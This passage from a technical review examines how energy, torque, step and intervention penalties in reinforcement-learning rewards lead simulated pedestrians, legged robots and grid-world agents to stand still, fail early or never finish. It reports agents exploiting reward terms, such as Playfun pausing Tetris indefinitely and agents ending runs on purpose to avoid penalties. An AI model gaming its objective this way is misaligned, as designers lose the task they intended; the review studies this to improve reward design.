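Guy and colleagues had arrived at the same number in a different way. Their simulated pedestrians don't learn. A planner chooses each one's velocity to minimize the energy used over the next few seconds plus the energy needed to walk from there to the destination at the efficient speed. It counts the second part as 2√(2.23 × 1.26) per metre. Standing still uses energy without shortening the remaining trip, so a pedestrian waits only when the crowd leaves no option that uses less energy. Minimizing only energy, the planner reproduced the lanes that form when two crowds pass through each other and the arch of people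 that builds up around a narrow exit. The energy model itself therefore doesn't cause inaction. Inaction can arise when a learner is able to end a run without arriving and without being penalized for the remaining distance.

The progress reward also removes the local optimum. From a standstill, even a slight movement in the right direction immediately raises the score, and a movement in the wrong direction lowers it, so the agent can learn which way to go without completing a whole trip. As in Curi and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, frequent feedback about distance makes an effort penalty much less dangerous. But straight-line distance can mislead an agent when a wall is in the way. Guy and colleagues' planner handles hidden destinations with a chain of intermediate goals, each visible from the last, and a learner could measure its progress along a similar route.

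### What happened in training

The 2023 experiments trained agents in a range of crowd scenarios and compared rewards by the energy efficiency of the resulting movement. Minimizing energy directly worked when the reward also included a suitably scaled term guiding the agent toward its goal. An energy penalty alone did not work, as the calculation predicts. The calculation assumes one agent walking in a straight line at constant speed, so the exact value of 3.35 is better treated as a starting point when agents have to slow down and go around each other.

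Kwiatkowski and colleagues' 2022 reward had avoided the problem without penalizing energy use. At each step, it subtracted 0.75 times the difference between the agent's speed and 1.33 m/s. Standing still therefore lost the agent about one point per step, making it one of the worst options. This kind of term also needs tuning. In the 8-metre example, the maximum speed was best when the weight was below about 0.09. Squaring the difference in speeds matched the energy curve more closely, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it raised the best speed to 1.39 m/s.

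Other designers give their agents a separate incentive to reach the goal. *Physics of anticipatory active matter, with application to crowd dynamics* (2026) still models energy use as a constant plus a multiple of speed squared, but adds a penalty for not being at the target. In *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), which simulates people pressing buttons, one of the reward functions gives 8 points for pressing the correct button and subtracts effort at every step. Until the agent presses the button, it also loses up to 0.1 points per step depending on its distance from the button, so it loses points even if it keeps its arm still. Designers of walking robots likewise combine penalties on motor energy and torque with a reward for moving.

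People, too, seem to care about more than energy. Carlisle and Kuo (2023), in *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking*, found that a model that minimizes energy plus a penalty for time explains how people speed up and slow down on short walks better than a model that minimizes energy alone. Even the energy-only account of human walking is based on the assumption that the person is going somewhere.

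### The crowd with the lowest energy use

Energy use can also be a misleading measure of success when it isn't part of the reward. In 2022 experiments, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained 50 agents to cross at the intersection of two corridors and varied the penalty for collisions. Up to a penalty of 1, energy use and collisions changed much as the researchers had expected. At a penalty of 20, most of the agents stood still and fewer reached their destinations, yet this crowd used the least energy of all those compared.

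These agents stood still to avoid collisions, not to save effort. It is less clear whether standing still was their best policy. If these runs used the same speed term as the paper's main reward, a stationary agent lost about a point at every step, and an agent that crossed without touching anyone would have scored far higher. That would mean the agents got stuck on a poor policy during training, as Knox and colleagues warned could happen to cars with a high crash penalty.

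Energy use looked good because the runs were so short that an agent standing still used less energy before time ran out than it would have used on the trip. This is the same time-limit problem as before, now affecting the evaluation. With some other design choices, one group of agents crossed efficiently while the other never set off. Energy use was again very low, and the success rate leveled off at 50%.

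A researcher who ranked these crowds by energy alone would pick the one that mostly stayed where it started. Reporting the success rate next to the energy figure exposes the problem, as it did here. Averaging energy over completed trips only is riskier, because agents that attempt just the easy trips will look efficient. If a single number is necessary, the evaluation can add a penalty for the unfinished distance, as Guy and colleagues' planner does. In the 8-metre example, an agent that never moves would then score 37.2 + 26.8 = 64.0, while one that walks would score 26.8.

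## Walking robots penalised for energy and torque

A legged robot has to coordinate a dozen motors to move at all, whereas the simulated pedestrians only had to choose how fast and where to walk. The robot's designers commonly subtract penalties for power, abrupt movement or torque (the turning force at a joint) from its reward.

### What robots do when force is free

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) examined what simulated robots learn when force carries no penalty. The trained controllers often switched between full force in one direction and full force in the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. Controllers trained to use only those two extremes did about as well as ordinary ones on most of the tasks.

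The reason is that in many machines the effect of a force is proportional to its size. Suppose a motor can apply any force *a* between −1 and 1, and let *b* be the amount by which an extra unit of force would improve the robot's future reward at that moment. The best force then depends on the penalty:

| Penalty | Quantity to maximize | Best force |
|---|---|---|
| None | $ba$ | Full force, in whichever direction helps |
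| Size of the force | $ba - \lvert a \rvert$ | Zero if *b* is between −1 and 1, otherwise full force |
| Square of the force | $ba - a^2$ | *b*/2, up to full force |

A penalty on the size of the force creates situations in which doing nothing is best. If the penalty is on the square of the force, the robot pushes gently in those situations instead, because a very small force incurs almost no penalty.

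On real hardware, constant switching between extremes can damage the machine. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot without an energy penalty, and its feet tapped the ground at high frequency. They warn that such movements can burn out the motors.

Penalties can also cause the exploration failure seen in the pendulum tasks. When Seyde and colleagues made the reward sparse and penalised force, ordinary controllers for a cart-pole and a simulated walker scored zero. Controllers that could only apply full force solved both tasks because they could not stop applying force.

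### A four-legged robot that learned to stand

Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a fairly typical walking reward. Solo12 is a small robot with three motors in each leg, and its task is to follow a commanded velocity:

$$\text{reward} = c\,e^{-\lVert v_{\text{command}} - v \rVert^2} - \text{penalties}.$$

Here *v* combines the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and *c* is a constant. The penalties cover feet that slip or barely leave the ground, a body that tilts or bounces, joints far from their starting angles, power lost in the motors, and jerky commands. The power term is the sum of losses from friction and from heat in the motor coils, and the heat grows with the square of the torque.

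A robot that stands in its starting pose avoids almost all of these penalties, though the torque needed to hold up its body still heats its motors a little. Aractingi and colleagues observed that the robot could therefore learn to ignore the velocity command and stand still.

The velocity term gives a robot substantial reward for standing still when the commanded speed is low. If the command is to walk forward at 0.5 m/s, a motionless robot still earns e^−0.25, or 78% of the maximum. At 1.5 m/s it earns about 11%. Averaged over the full range of commands that Aractingi and colleagues used, a robot that never moves would collect about 32% of the velocity reward. A robot just starting to learn to walk may not earn much more than that, and it will slip, tilt and jerk as it tries.

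To solve this problem, Aractingi and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rises slowly from 0 to 1 during training. The robot first learns to follow commands however it can, and the growing penalties then refine its gait. They credit this curriculum to Hwangbo and colleagues, who developed a reinforcement learning method for a larger four-legged robot called ANYmal.

Over three runs each, robots trained with the curriculum learned faster and finished with a higher average reward. Robots trained without it kept their penalties low but followed the velocity command poorly. The factor is 1 by the end of training, so both groups then faced the same objective. The robots that followed commands well scored higher under it, which means the others had got stuck on a worse solution during training.

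Rough ground had a similar effect when the robots faced it from the start of training instead of near the end. Even with the penalty curriculum, they kept their penalties low and followed the command poorly. Harder ground makes an early attempt less likely to succeed, and under the break-even rule, a lower chance of success discourages acting just as a larger penalty does.

Removing the penalties did not solve the problem. Robots trained only on velocity followed commands as well as possible, but their total reward was very low when Aractingi and colleagues included the penalties.

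### Standing still when effort is almost free

An effort term in the reward isn't always to blame when an agent stands still. Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, describe a competition to control a simulated person with a prosthetic leg. In the final round, the agent had to match a requested velocity for up to 1,000 steps and earned

$$10 - (\text{velocity error})^2 - 0.001 \times (\text{sum of squared muscle activations})$$

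points at each step. Mattias Ljungström, whose entry came fourth, reported that this reward led to agents that were "satisfied with standing still".

The effort term was far too small to explain this. With 19 muscles, it could subtract at most 0.019 points per step, and it lowered the scores of the second-placed team's agents by only 6 or 7 points out of a possible 10,000. Ljungström blamed the low penalty for not moving. At a requested speed of 1.25 m/s, an agent that stands still earns 10 − 1.25², or about 8.4 points per step.

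Walking was also risky, because a fall ended the run. An agent that walked perfectly until it fell had to stay up for about 844 of the 1,000 steps to match one that never moved. The top entries scored over 9,900, so standing still was not the best policy, but an agent had to walk fairly well before walking scored better. The risk of falling could therefore keep an agent standing still, as the effort penalty could on Solo12.

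Ljungström multiplied the velocity penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, so a motionless agent received −2 points per step when the target speed was 1.25 m/s. Aditya Bhatt, who came eighth, changed the reward to 10 divided by (1 + the squared velocity error), which gave the same motionless agent about 3.9. An agent that matched the target velocity exactly still earned 10 under either formula.

### Gaits that come from saving energy

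Fu and colleagues' main experiment shows how much an energy penalty can help when the rest of the reward keeps the robot moving. They trained a four-legged robot called A1 to move at a target speed. At every step it received a bonus of 20 times the target speed for staying upright, lost 20 times its speed error, and lost 0.04 times its motor power. (Smaller penalties discouraged drifting sideways and turning.) For a robot moving straight ahead at speed *v*, up to the target, the reward simplifies to

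$$20v - 0.04P,$$

where *P* is the power. It comes from torque times joint speed, so it is zero when the joints don't move. A motionless robot therefore scores zero, and any increase in speed raises its score unless it takes a great deal of power.

The reward for one metre of progress is 20 points, enough to offset the penalty for using 500 joules. Fu and colleagues report that the trained robot used between 31 and 91 units of energy per metre. If those units are joules, the reward for moving was more than five times the energy penalty. For the simulated pedestrians, such a large reward for progress would have made top speed the best choice. The A1's reward falls above the target speed, so it has no incentive to go faster.

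The robot still went through a phase of inaction. Around the 500th of 15,000 training rounds, it had learned to stand still with minimal energy use, and it began to walk only later. Anyone who had stopped training during the inactive phase could have concluded that the penalty was too high.

Fu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each of three speeds, using the same penalty weight for all three. At 0.375 m/s the robot walked, placing one foot at a time. At 0.9 m/s it trotted, with diagonally opposite legs moving together, and at 1.5 m/s it bounced, spending about half of each cycle in the air. The reward did not describe any of these gaits. The learned controllers used less energy per metre than a conventional controller that plans ahead using a model of the robot: 65% less when walking, 47% less when trotting and 3% less when bouncing.

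The energy penalty did not produce these gaits by itself. All ten controllers that Fu and colleagues trained on perfectly flat ground developed unnatural, unstable gaits, and training on slightly uneven ground fixed this. A single controller trained at all speeds at once learned only to walk and trot unless it was first trained to imitate the three specialists.

### How large the penalty can get

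Two papers from 2026 varied the penalty weight more systematically. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 on rough terrain, raising the weight of the energy penalty from zero to its final value over 12,000 rounds. They measured efficiency by the cost of transport, the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance it covers.

In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) first trained DoubleBee, a two-wheeled robot whose tilting propellers help it up steps, to climb with no energy penalty. They then continued training five copies, each with a different weight on the energy penalty.

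The table below compares their results with those from a similar test on Solo12. The weights multiply different quantities on each robot, so they are comparable only within one robot.

| Robot | Penalty weight | Energy | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo12 | 0 | 17.7 W | Speed error 0.08 m/s |
| | 4 | 10.2 W | Speed error 0.15 m/s |
| | 10 | 7.7 W | Speed error 0.20 m/s |
| | 20 | 5.5 W | Speed error 0.28 m/s |
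| Go2 | 0 | Cost of transport 1.18 | Terrain level 3.72 |
| | 0.008 | Cost of transport 0.28 | Terrain level 3.11 |
| DoubleBee | 0 | 740 J in runs that climbed one step | 52.6% of runs cleared a step |
| | 4 | 658 J | 39.8% |
| | 8 | 505 J | 11.8% |

On the Solo12 robot, a penalty weight of 4 reduced power use by 42% with a modest loss of accuracy. Aractingi and colleagues say that training fails at weights above 10, although they also report a result for 20. The robot trained with a weight of 20 had not stopped, since a motionless robot would have had a speed error of 1.5 m/s in this test.

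Kordos and colleagues cut the Go2's cost of transport by 76%, but the terrain it could handle was somewhat easier. The robot learned to walk at every penalty weight they tested. One likely reason is that their velocity reward falls off more steeply than Solo12's. When the command is 1 m/s, a motionless Go2 earns about 2% of the velocity reward, while a motionless Solo12 would earn 37%. However, the steeper reward is nearly flat around zero speed, so it gives a motionless robot less guidance toward walking.

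The penalty was also less harmful than the loss of terrain level in simulation suggests. Kordos and colleagues tested both controllers on a real Go2, on a course with a 10 cm platform, a 20 cm platform and a ramp down. The controller trained with the energy penalty completed the course in four of five attempts, and the one trained without the penalty failed all five. The unpenalized gait left the robot with no foot on the ground about a quarter of the time, which probably made it more sensitive to small timing errors. The penalized robot trotted at every speed, whereas Fu and colleagues' robot changed gait, so saving energy does not always produce a different gait for each speed.

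Kordos and colleagues found that robots that could not see the terrain made little progress on it, whether or not they were trained with an energy penalty. This suggests that they did not fail because the penalty discouraged them from lifting their feet.

DoubleBee is the clearest case of a penalty becoming too large. As the penalty weight increased, the robot's success rate fell at first, held steady between 4 and 6, then dropped sharply at 8, where most runs never cleared a step. All five copies started from a controller that could already climb, so a failure to learn climbing can't explain the drop.

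A rough calculation suggests that a robot of this skill would lose more points than it gained by trying to climb. Reaching the goal earned a bonus of 1,000 points, plus compensation for the reward the robot gave up by ending the run early. With a weight of 4, the trained robot drew 286 watts on average. At that power, the penalty for a full 12-second run is about 600 points at a weight of 4 and about 1,200 at a weight of 8. A quick climb is penalised far less, so a reliable climber should still gain points overall, but a robot that usually fails may not. Li and colleagues trained only one robot at each weight, so chance may also have contributed to the collapse.

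A curriculum won't help if the final penalty weight is too high. It can get a robot past the early stage of training, when acting scores badly, but training still ends with the full penalty, and how training began doesn't change which policy is best under that penalty.

### Comparing energy at equal work

Li and colleagues compared energy use across runs in which the robot climbed the same number of steps. Otherwise, a robot that climbed less would have looked more efficient, as the motionless pedestrians did.

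Comparing only successful runs leaves out the energy spent on failures. DoubleBee fails about 0.9 times for every success with no penalty, and about 7.5 times at a weight of 8. If a failed run uses half as much energy as a successful one, each success takes about 1,070 joules in total with no penalty and about 2,390 joules at a weight of 8. The penalised robot used a third less energy on successful climbs, but under this assumption it would use more than twice as much per success once failures are included.

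The true figure depends on how much energy failed attempts use, which can be more than successful ones. On the physical DoubleBee, successful climbs of two steps used 823 joules on average, while a run in which the robot jammed used 1,788.

Cost of transport avoids part of the problem by dividing by distance, so a robot can't improve its figure just by standing still. Kordos and colleagues gave no figure for their blind robots, which covered too little ground for it to be meaningful. Distance is a good measure of work only if the ground is comparable, so the team measured every controller's cost of transport on flat terrain and reported the terrain level separately.

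### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

A designer can also set a limit on energy and let the robot maximize its other rewards within that limit. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ECO* with BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall. They had first tried nine penalty weights with PPO, the algorithm that trained the pedestrians. Low weights saved no energy, while high weights made the robot unstable and it fell often.

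Their method maximizes

$$R - \lambda(E - b),$$

where *R* is the expected reward from everything except the limits, *E* is the expected energy use and *b* is the limit. (A second limit, on asymmetry between left and right, works the same way.) The multiplier λ acts as a penalty weight that adjusts itself. It starts at zero, rises while the robot uses more energy than the limit allows, and falls back toward zero when the robot uses less. A fixed penalty rewards every further saving, however little energy the robot already uses, but with a limit the pressure to save eases once the robot is below it.

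The standard method used roughly 100 joules in a 24-second run at 0.1 m/s, so Huang and colleagues tested limits from 20 to 100 joules in steps of 20. They chose 60 joules, an average of 2.5 watts, because it was the lowest limit that let the robot stay upright about as long as with the standard method, within the same amount of training.

On the physical robot, the resulting controller used 1.75 watts on average, compared with 3.91 for PPO with an energy penalty and 9.12 for a conventional planning controller. All three walked at about 0.12 m/s, so slower walking doesn't explain the difference. In simulated tests, the robot withstood pushes about as well as it did with the PPO controller.

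In principle, a fixed penalty with the same weight as the final λ should favor the same gait. The limit probably helps because λ starts at zero, so the robot begins to learn without any energy penalty, much as it would under Aractingi and colleagues' curriculum. A limit in joules is also easier to choose than a weight that converts joules into points.

A limit can still lead to inaction if it is lower than the energy needed for the task. Huang and colleagues, like Fu and colleagues, measure energy as torque times joint speed, so standing still uses none and always satisfies the limit. If the most efficient walk takes 50 joules and the limit is 25, the robot can't complete the walk in every run. Because the limit applies to average energy use, the robot could walk in half of its runs and stand still in the rest.

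BRUCE's reward for speed would do little to prevent the robot from standing still, because a motionless robot still earns about 90% of that reward when commanded to walk at 0.1 m/s. The stronger incentives to move come from terms that reward the robot for lifting its feet and for keeping them in time with a clock.

The robot could also get stuck standing still while it is learning. Early attempts at walking waste energy, and if λ rises quickly, standing may score best before the robot has learned to walk efficiently. Because a standing robot is under the limit, λ would fall again, unlike a fixed penalty, and walking would become worthwhile. The robot will recover only if it is still exploring enough to try walking.

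A limit that suits one task may also be too strict for another. Huang and colleagues set a limit of 80 joules for walking at 0.2 m/s and 60 joules for slower walking. In one simulator, the robot used 2.85 watts at 0.2 m/s, which would have exceeded the 60-joule limit. Stairs require higher steps and even more energy, so the researchers suggest relaxing the limit when the robot is about to climb.

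## Penalties for every time step, and agents that end the task early

When every time step carries the same penalty, an agent can stop losing points only by ending the run. In many tasks, the run ends when the agent succeeds or when it fails, for example because a robot falls, a car crashes or a player dies. Whether the agent scores higher by failing depends on the size of the penalty and on how much sooner it can fail than succeed.

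### A corridor with a pit

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a pit one step to its left and a goal *n* steps to its right. The pit is worth −1, the goal is worth +1, and reaching either ends the run. Each step loses *c* points. Walking to the goal scores 1 − *nc*, while stepping into the pit scores −1 − *c*, so the pit is better when

$$-1 - c > 1 - nc, \qquad \text{that is, when } c > \frac{2}{n-1}.$$

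With the goal 11 steps away, the threshold is a step penalty of 0.2. At a penalty of 0.1, the goal scores −0.1 and the pit −1.1. At 0.3, the pit scores better, with −1.3 against −2.3 for the goal. Standing still for 100 steps at that penalty would score −30, far worse than either. Discounting, which made the simulated pedestrians stand still, has little effect here because a factor of 0.99 only raises the threshold to 0.201.

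An untrained agent can learn to head for the pit at a much lower penalty. An agent that steps left or right at random reaches the goal before the pit in only one of every 12 runs on average, and its runs last 11 steps on average. Its expected score is therefore about −0.83 − 11*c*, which is worse than walking straight into the pit once *c* exceeds 1/60, or about 0.017. Between 0.017 and 0.2, the agent faces a learning trap, because walking straight into the pit scores better than moving at random, even though walking to the goal would score higher still. Above 0.2 the pit really is the best policy, so the penalty is set too high unless each step is actually that bad for the designer.

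### How the best policy changes in a grid world

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition, 2010) gives a well-known example in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions*. An agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. It starts at the bottom left. An exit worth +1 is at the top right, and an exit worth −1 is directly below it. Each move has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction and a 10% chance of slipping to each side. If the agent bumps into a wall, it stays where it is.

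Every square except the exits gives the same reward, and there is no discounting. The best policy depends on that reward:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round where the short one passes the −1 exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of slipping into −1 at all |
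| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. Gao (2021) writes in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that the policy is generally more conservative when conditions are better.

One of the thresholds comes from the corner below the −1 exit. If the agent tries to leave the corner by moving left, it has a one-in-nine chance of slipping up into that exit before it gets out. Ending at −1 instead of +1 loses 2 points, so the risk lowers the average score by 0.222 points. The agent can avoid the risk by pushing down against the bottom wall until a slip carries it left. This lengthens the run by about 10.03 steps on average, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty per step is less than 0.222/10.03, or about 0.0221.

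The square to the left of the bad exit is at the other extreme. From there, walking into the bad exit instead of trying for the good one shortens the run by 0.93 steps on average and lowers the expected exit reward by 1.53 points. It therefore raises the expected total reward only when the penalty per step is more than about 1.65 points.

That differs slightly from the third edition's 1.6284, and thresholds vary between versions of the example. Smith's course slides, *Expectimax and Utilities*, give −1.65 for the lowest threshold, which agrees with the calculation, but −0.03 instead of −0.0221 for the start of the risk-free range. The likely reason for the difference is that the agent stops taking risks at about −0.0274 in the square beside the bad exit, but only at −0.0221 in the corner below it.

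### The hidden zero after a run ends

In all these examples, the agent gets no further rewards or penalties after the run ends, so it does better to end the run early if every remaining step would lose points and to continue if every step would earn them. Adding a constant to every step's reward can therefore reverse the best policy when the agent can end a run.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves will immediately take an action that leads to certain death if all its rewards are negative. When rewards are between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, but subtracting 1 from every reward makes it the best, because the value of being dead stays at zero while all other values fall. The subtraction doesn't change the agent's behavior if the designer gives death an explicit reward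 and lowers it along with the others.

A penalty for every time step can also make a learning algorithm look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two in which the agent can either move back and forth between two situations until time runs out or end the run early. The reward for each step is +1 in the first task and -1 in the second. An algorithm with a built-in bias toward short runs will do badly on the first task but well on the second, so a researcher who tested it only on the second might conclude that it had learned the task.

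### Step penalties that nobody intended

A designer can create a step penalty by accident. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, and some methods generate the reward automatically. They train a network called a discriminator to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output, *D*, is close to 1 for actions that look like the expert's and close to 0 for those that don't. The agent's reward is calculated from *D*.

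Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that the usual formulas favor long or short runs whatever the expert does:

| Reward formula | Sign | Built-in preference |
|---|---|---|
| log *D* | Always negative | End the run early |
| −log(1 − *D*) | Always positive | Never finish |
| log *D* − log(1 − *D*) | Either | End early at the start of training |

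The third formula penalizes the agent early in training, even though it looks balanced, because an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert and *D* therefore starts low. At *D* = 0.1, the agent loses about 2.2 points per step. Kostrikov and colleagues say that agents trained this way often end their runs early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert.

They used a small example to show the opposite problem. The expert goes from situation 1 to situation 2 and then to the goal. An agent copies the first move, goes back to situation 1, and then follows the expert's whole route. The discriminator gives the backward move a reward near zero because the expert never makes it, but the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour scores worse than the direct route only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of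 the reward for the last one. With an ideal discriminator it is about 63%, so the detour scores higher than copying the expert.

A built-in preference can even look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep hopping without falling over, but replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5. The agent got the same positive reward at every step, so it was rewarded just for staying up and received no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, better than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly.

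Their remedy is to stop assuming that a finished run is worth zero. They add a final "ended" state to the data and let the discriminator score it like any other. If the expert's runs end because it reaches the goal, the discriminator learns that ending is something experts do. If only the agent's runs end, because it keeps falling, the discriminator learns the opposite. The agent then counts the ended state's reward at every later step, as if the run had continued. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps add up to 99 times the reward for one. (Calculating this sum directly was much less stable in practice than letting the agent learn it.)

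Kostrikov and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. An agent with the always-positive reward and no ended state failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. The new method learned quickly, but it also used the third formula in the table, so the ended state may not be the only reason it succeeded. Still, the first agent's failure is what one would expect when an agent earns more by never finishing.

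### Making failure worse than continuing

Designers who write the reward themselves can penalize failure or give the agent a bonus for every step it survives. Fu and colleagues' walking robot received a bonus for staying upright. One of these is often necessary when researchers stop a simulated run as soon as the robot has clearly failed, which they commonly do because it usually speeds up training. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found that in a pendulum-balancing task, stopping early while counting only penalties created a new local optimum, in which the agent ended the run as soon as possible. Either a penalty for ending the run or a survival bonus can counteract this, but if the survival bonus is too large, the agent has a reason never to finish, like the agent in the grid with positive rewards.

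*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) gives a way to calculate a sufficient penalty for failure. Its agent searches for a design that reaches a target value and loses 1 point each time it calls a simulator, up to a maximum of *L* calls. Since other steps are free, the agent could score a perfect zero by never calling the simulator and never finishing. The designers therefore added a penalty for any run that ended without reaching the target. If the agent has made *l* calls by then, the penalty is

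$$-(L - l) - 1.$$

The agent has already lost *l* points, so every failed run scores −*L* − 1 in total. The worst successful run scores −*L*, which is still better.

The same idea works for a penalty on every step. In the corridor, suppose the time limit is 100 steps and an agent that falls into the pit also receives the penalties for all remaining steps. At 0.3 points per step, falling into the pit scores −31 instead of −1.3, and walking to the goal scores −2.3. The agent has no reason to fail early, and it still scores higher by reaching the goal quickly. Without discounting, this makes any success better than any failure, though an agent that usually fails may still need help finding the goal.

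A designer can also drop the step penalty and penalize only the failure. *ESPO* (2026), a training method for language models, cuts off an attempt once a stopping rule predicts failure. The attempt gets a single penalty, and all earlier steps get zero reward. Before discounting, an early failure scores the same as a late one, so the model gains nothing by failing sooner.

Some agents avoid losing without ending the run. Tom Murphy's 2013 program Playfun played Nintendo games by searching for button presses that increased certain numbers in the game's memory. When it was about to lose at *Tetris*, it paused the game and left it paused. A penalty for every step, including paused ones, would have discouraged waiting, but it would also have given the program an incentive to lose quickly.

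### When a step penalty helps exploration

A step penalty can also make an agent explore far more efficiently, as Sowerby and colleagues' replication of the 1993 result showed. *Exploration with and without a Map*, by Koenig and Simmons, gives an example of how large the benefit can be. The agent moves through a numbered series of situations. From each one, a single action leads forward to the next, and the others lead back to every earlier situation. With ten situations, an agent that picks actions at random needs about 703,000 steps on average to reach the last one. Even a perfect explorer can need 165 steps if it tries all the backward actions first.

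Koenig and Simmons's agent starts by valuing every action at zero and loses 1 point per step. After each step, it updates the value of the action it just took to −1 plus the best value available in the next situation. An estimate of −5 therefore means that, as far as the agent can tell, the goal is at least five steps away. In the worst case, the number of steps it needs to reach the goal grows with *n*³, where *n* is the number of situations. There can be around *n*² actions to try, and after each one the agent may have to go back through up to *n* familiar situations. No other method that starts without a map has a slower-growing worst case across all such problems, although a method that builds a map can need far fewer steps on some of them.

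The benefit comes from initial values that are too high. With a penalty on every step and no other reward, every action's true value is negative, so an estimate of zero is always optimistic. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing the initial values makes the problem manageable even without a penalty. A penalty on movement alone has the opposite effect because zero is then the correct value for resting.

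A step penalty can make the right action easier to recognize, too. Sowerby and colleagues compared rewards in a chain of 60 situations, where the agent starts at the left end and has to reach the right end. Wasting one step at the start delays the goal by one step. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the delay costs the agent

$$0.95^{59} \times (1 - 0.95) \approx 0.0024.$$

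With a penalty of 1 per step instead, a wrong action adds one penalty at the end of the trip, discounted to 0.95^59, or about 0.0485. The difference between the right action and the wrong one is 20 times as large, so errors in the agent's estimates are less likely to hide it. The agent learned faster with the penalty. But the chain is an easy test of exploration, because an agent moving at random would reach the far end in about 3,500 steps.

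These results depend on conditions that many tasks don't meet. Koenig and Simmons's agent stores a separate estimate for each action, so a penalty for one action leaves the estimates for untried ones at zero. A neural network generalizes, so penalties in familiar places can lower its estimates for actions it has never tried, much as Osband and colleagues' cart-pole agent learned that pushing in general was bad. Koenig and Simmons also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other and that only reaching the goal ends the search, so their agent can waste time but can't end the task early by failing.

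## Agents that pay to intervene or to observe

Designers sometimes penalize an agent for acting or measuring because they want it to do so sparingly. A driving assistant should leave the wheel alone unless the driver is about to make a serious mistake, and a robot chemist shouldn't run an expensive measurement after every step. Some designers penalize a language model's tool calls for the same reason. The risk is that the agent never acts or measures at all.

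### Leaving most steps to a default policy

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, studied agents that can hand over their decisions. At each step, the agent either takes control and chooses an action itself or defers to a *default policy*, which could be a human driver, a hand-written program or random choice. Deferring is free, while taking control loses η points:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} r(s,a) - \eta & \text{if the agent takes control and picks action } a \\ r(s,\text{default's action}) & \text{if it defers.} \end{cases}$$

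Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total discounted reward the agent can expect after action *a* in situation *s*, including penalties for taking control later. The agent should take control only if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \text{average } Q \text{ of the default's actions} > \eta.$$

If the best action is worth 10 points and the default's choice is worth 9.6 on average, stepping in gains the agent an average of 0.4 points. It should step in if the penalty for doing so is 0.3 points, but not if it is 0.5.

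In one grid world, the agent had to cross three rivers on slippery bridges. It lost 100 points for falling in and earned 1 for reaching the goal. The default policy moved perfectly on land but at random on the bridges. Whenever the penalty for taking control was below a certain maximum, the best policy took control only on the bridges.

A designer can calculate that maximum before training. It is the largest gap in any situation, assuming the default policy makes every later choice. If the penalty is higher, no single intervention is worthwhile. A series of interventions isn't worthwhile either, because the agent would do better to drop the last one, and the same then applies to the one before it. But the largest gap may be in a situation that the default policy hardly ever reaches, such as one step from a treasure at the end of a maze. A penalty below the maximum therefore guarantees that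 intervening is worthwhile in some situation, but the agent may never reach it.

Jacq and colleagues tested a maze of this kind, in which the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The default policy moved the agent at random. As the penalty for taking control rose from 0.008 to 0.05, the best policy took control in fewer squares, until it did so only to move between rooms and near the treasure.

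They then added an apple that gave a small reward and ended the run, and trained agents by trial and error. With no penalty for taking control, the agents took the apple instead of the treasure. With a penalty of 0.03 they found the treasure, and with 0.05 they never took control. The 0.03 penalty helped because deferring meant moving at random, so the agents kept exploring. In the cart-pole tasks, by contrast, the option with no penalty left the pole hanging, and the agent learned nothing from it.

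It is less clear whether a penalty of 0.05 was too high or the agents got stuck. If the treasure is worth 1 point, an agent that takes control at every step must reach it within 28 steps to gain more than it loses at a penalty of 0.03, and within 18 at 0.05. An agent can save points by deferring for part of the way, and in the maze without the apple, the best policy still took control at 0.05. But with the apple, every random step risks ending the run early.

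The approach also worked on several Atari games where the default policy acted randomly. In Gravitar, the agent scored almost as much as a standard DQN agent while taking control on less than 10% of steps. In Frostbite, an agent with a low penalty for taking control scored twice as much as the standard agent. In Breakout, the agent took control just before the ball reached its paddle and let the random policy act the rest of the time.

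### Deciding whether to act before deciding how

LICRA (Learnable Impulse Control Reinforcement Algorithm), a method from *Timing Is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022), uses two learned policies. The first proposes an action. The second takes this proposal as input and decides whether to carry it out or do nothing. It should approve an action only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

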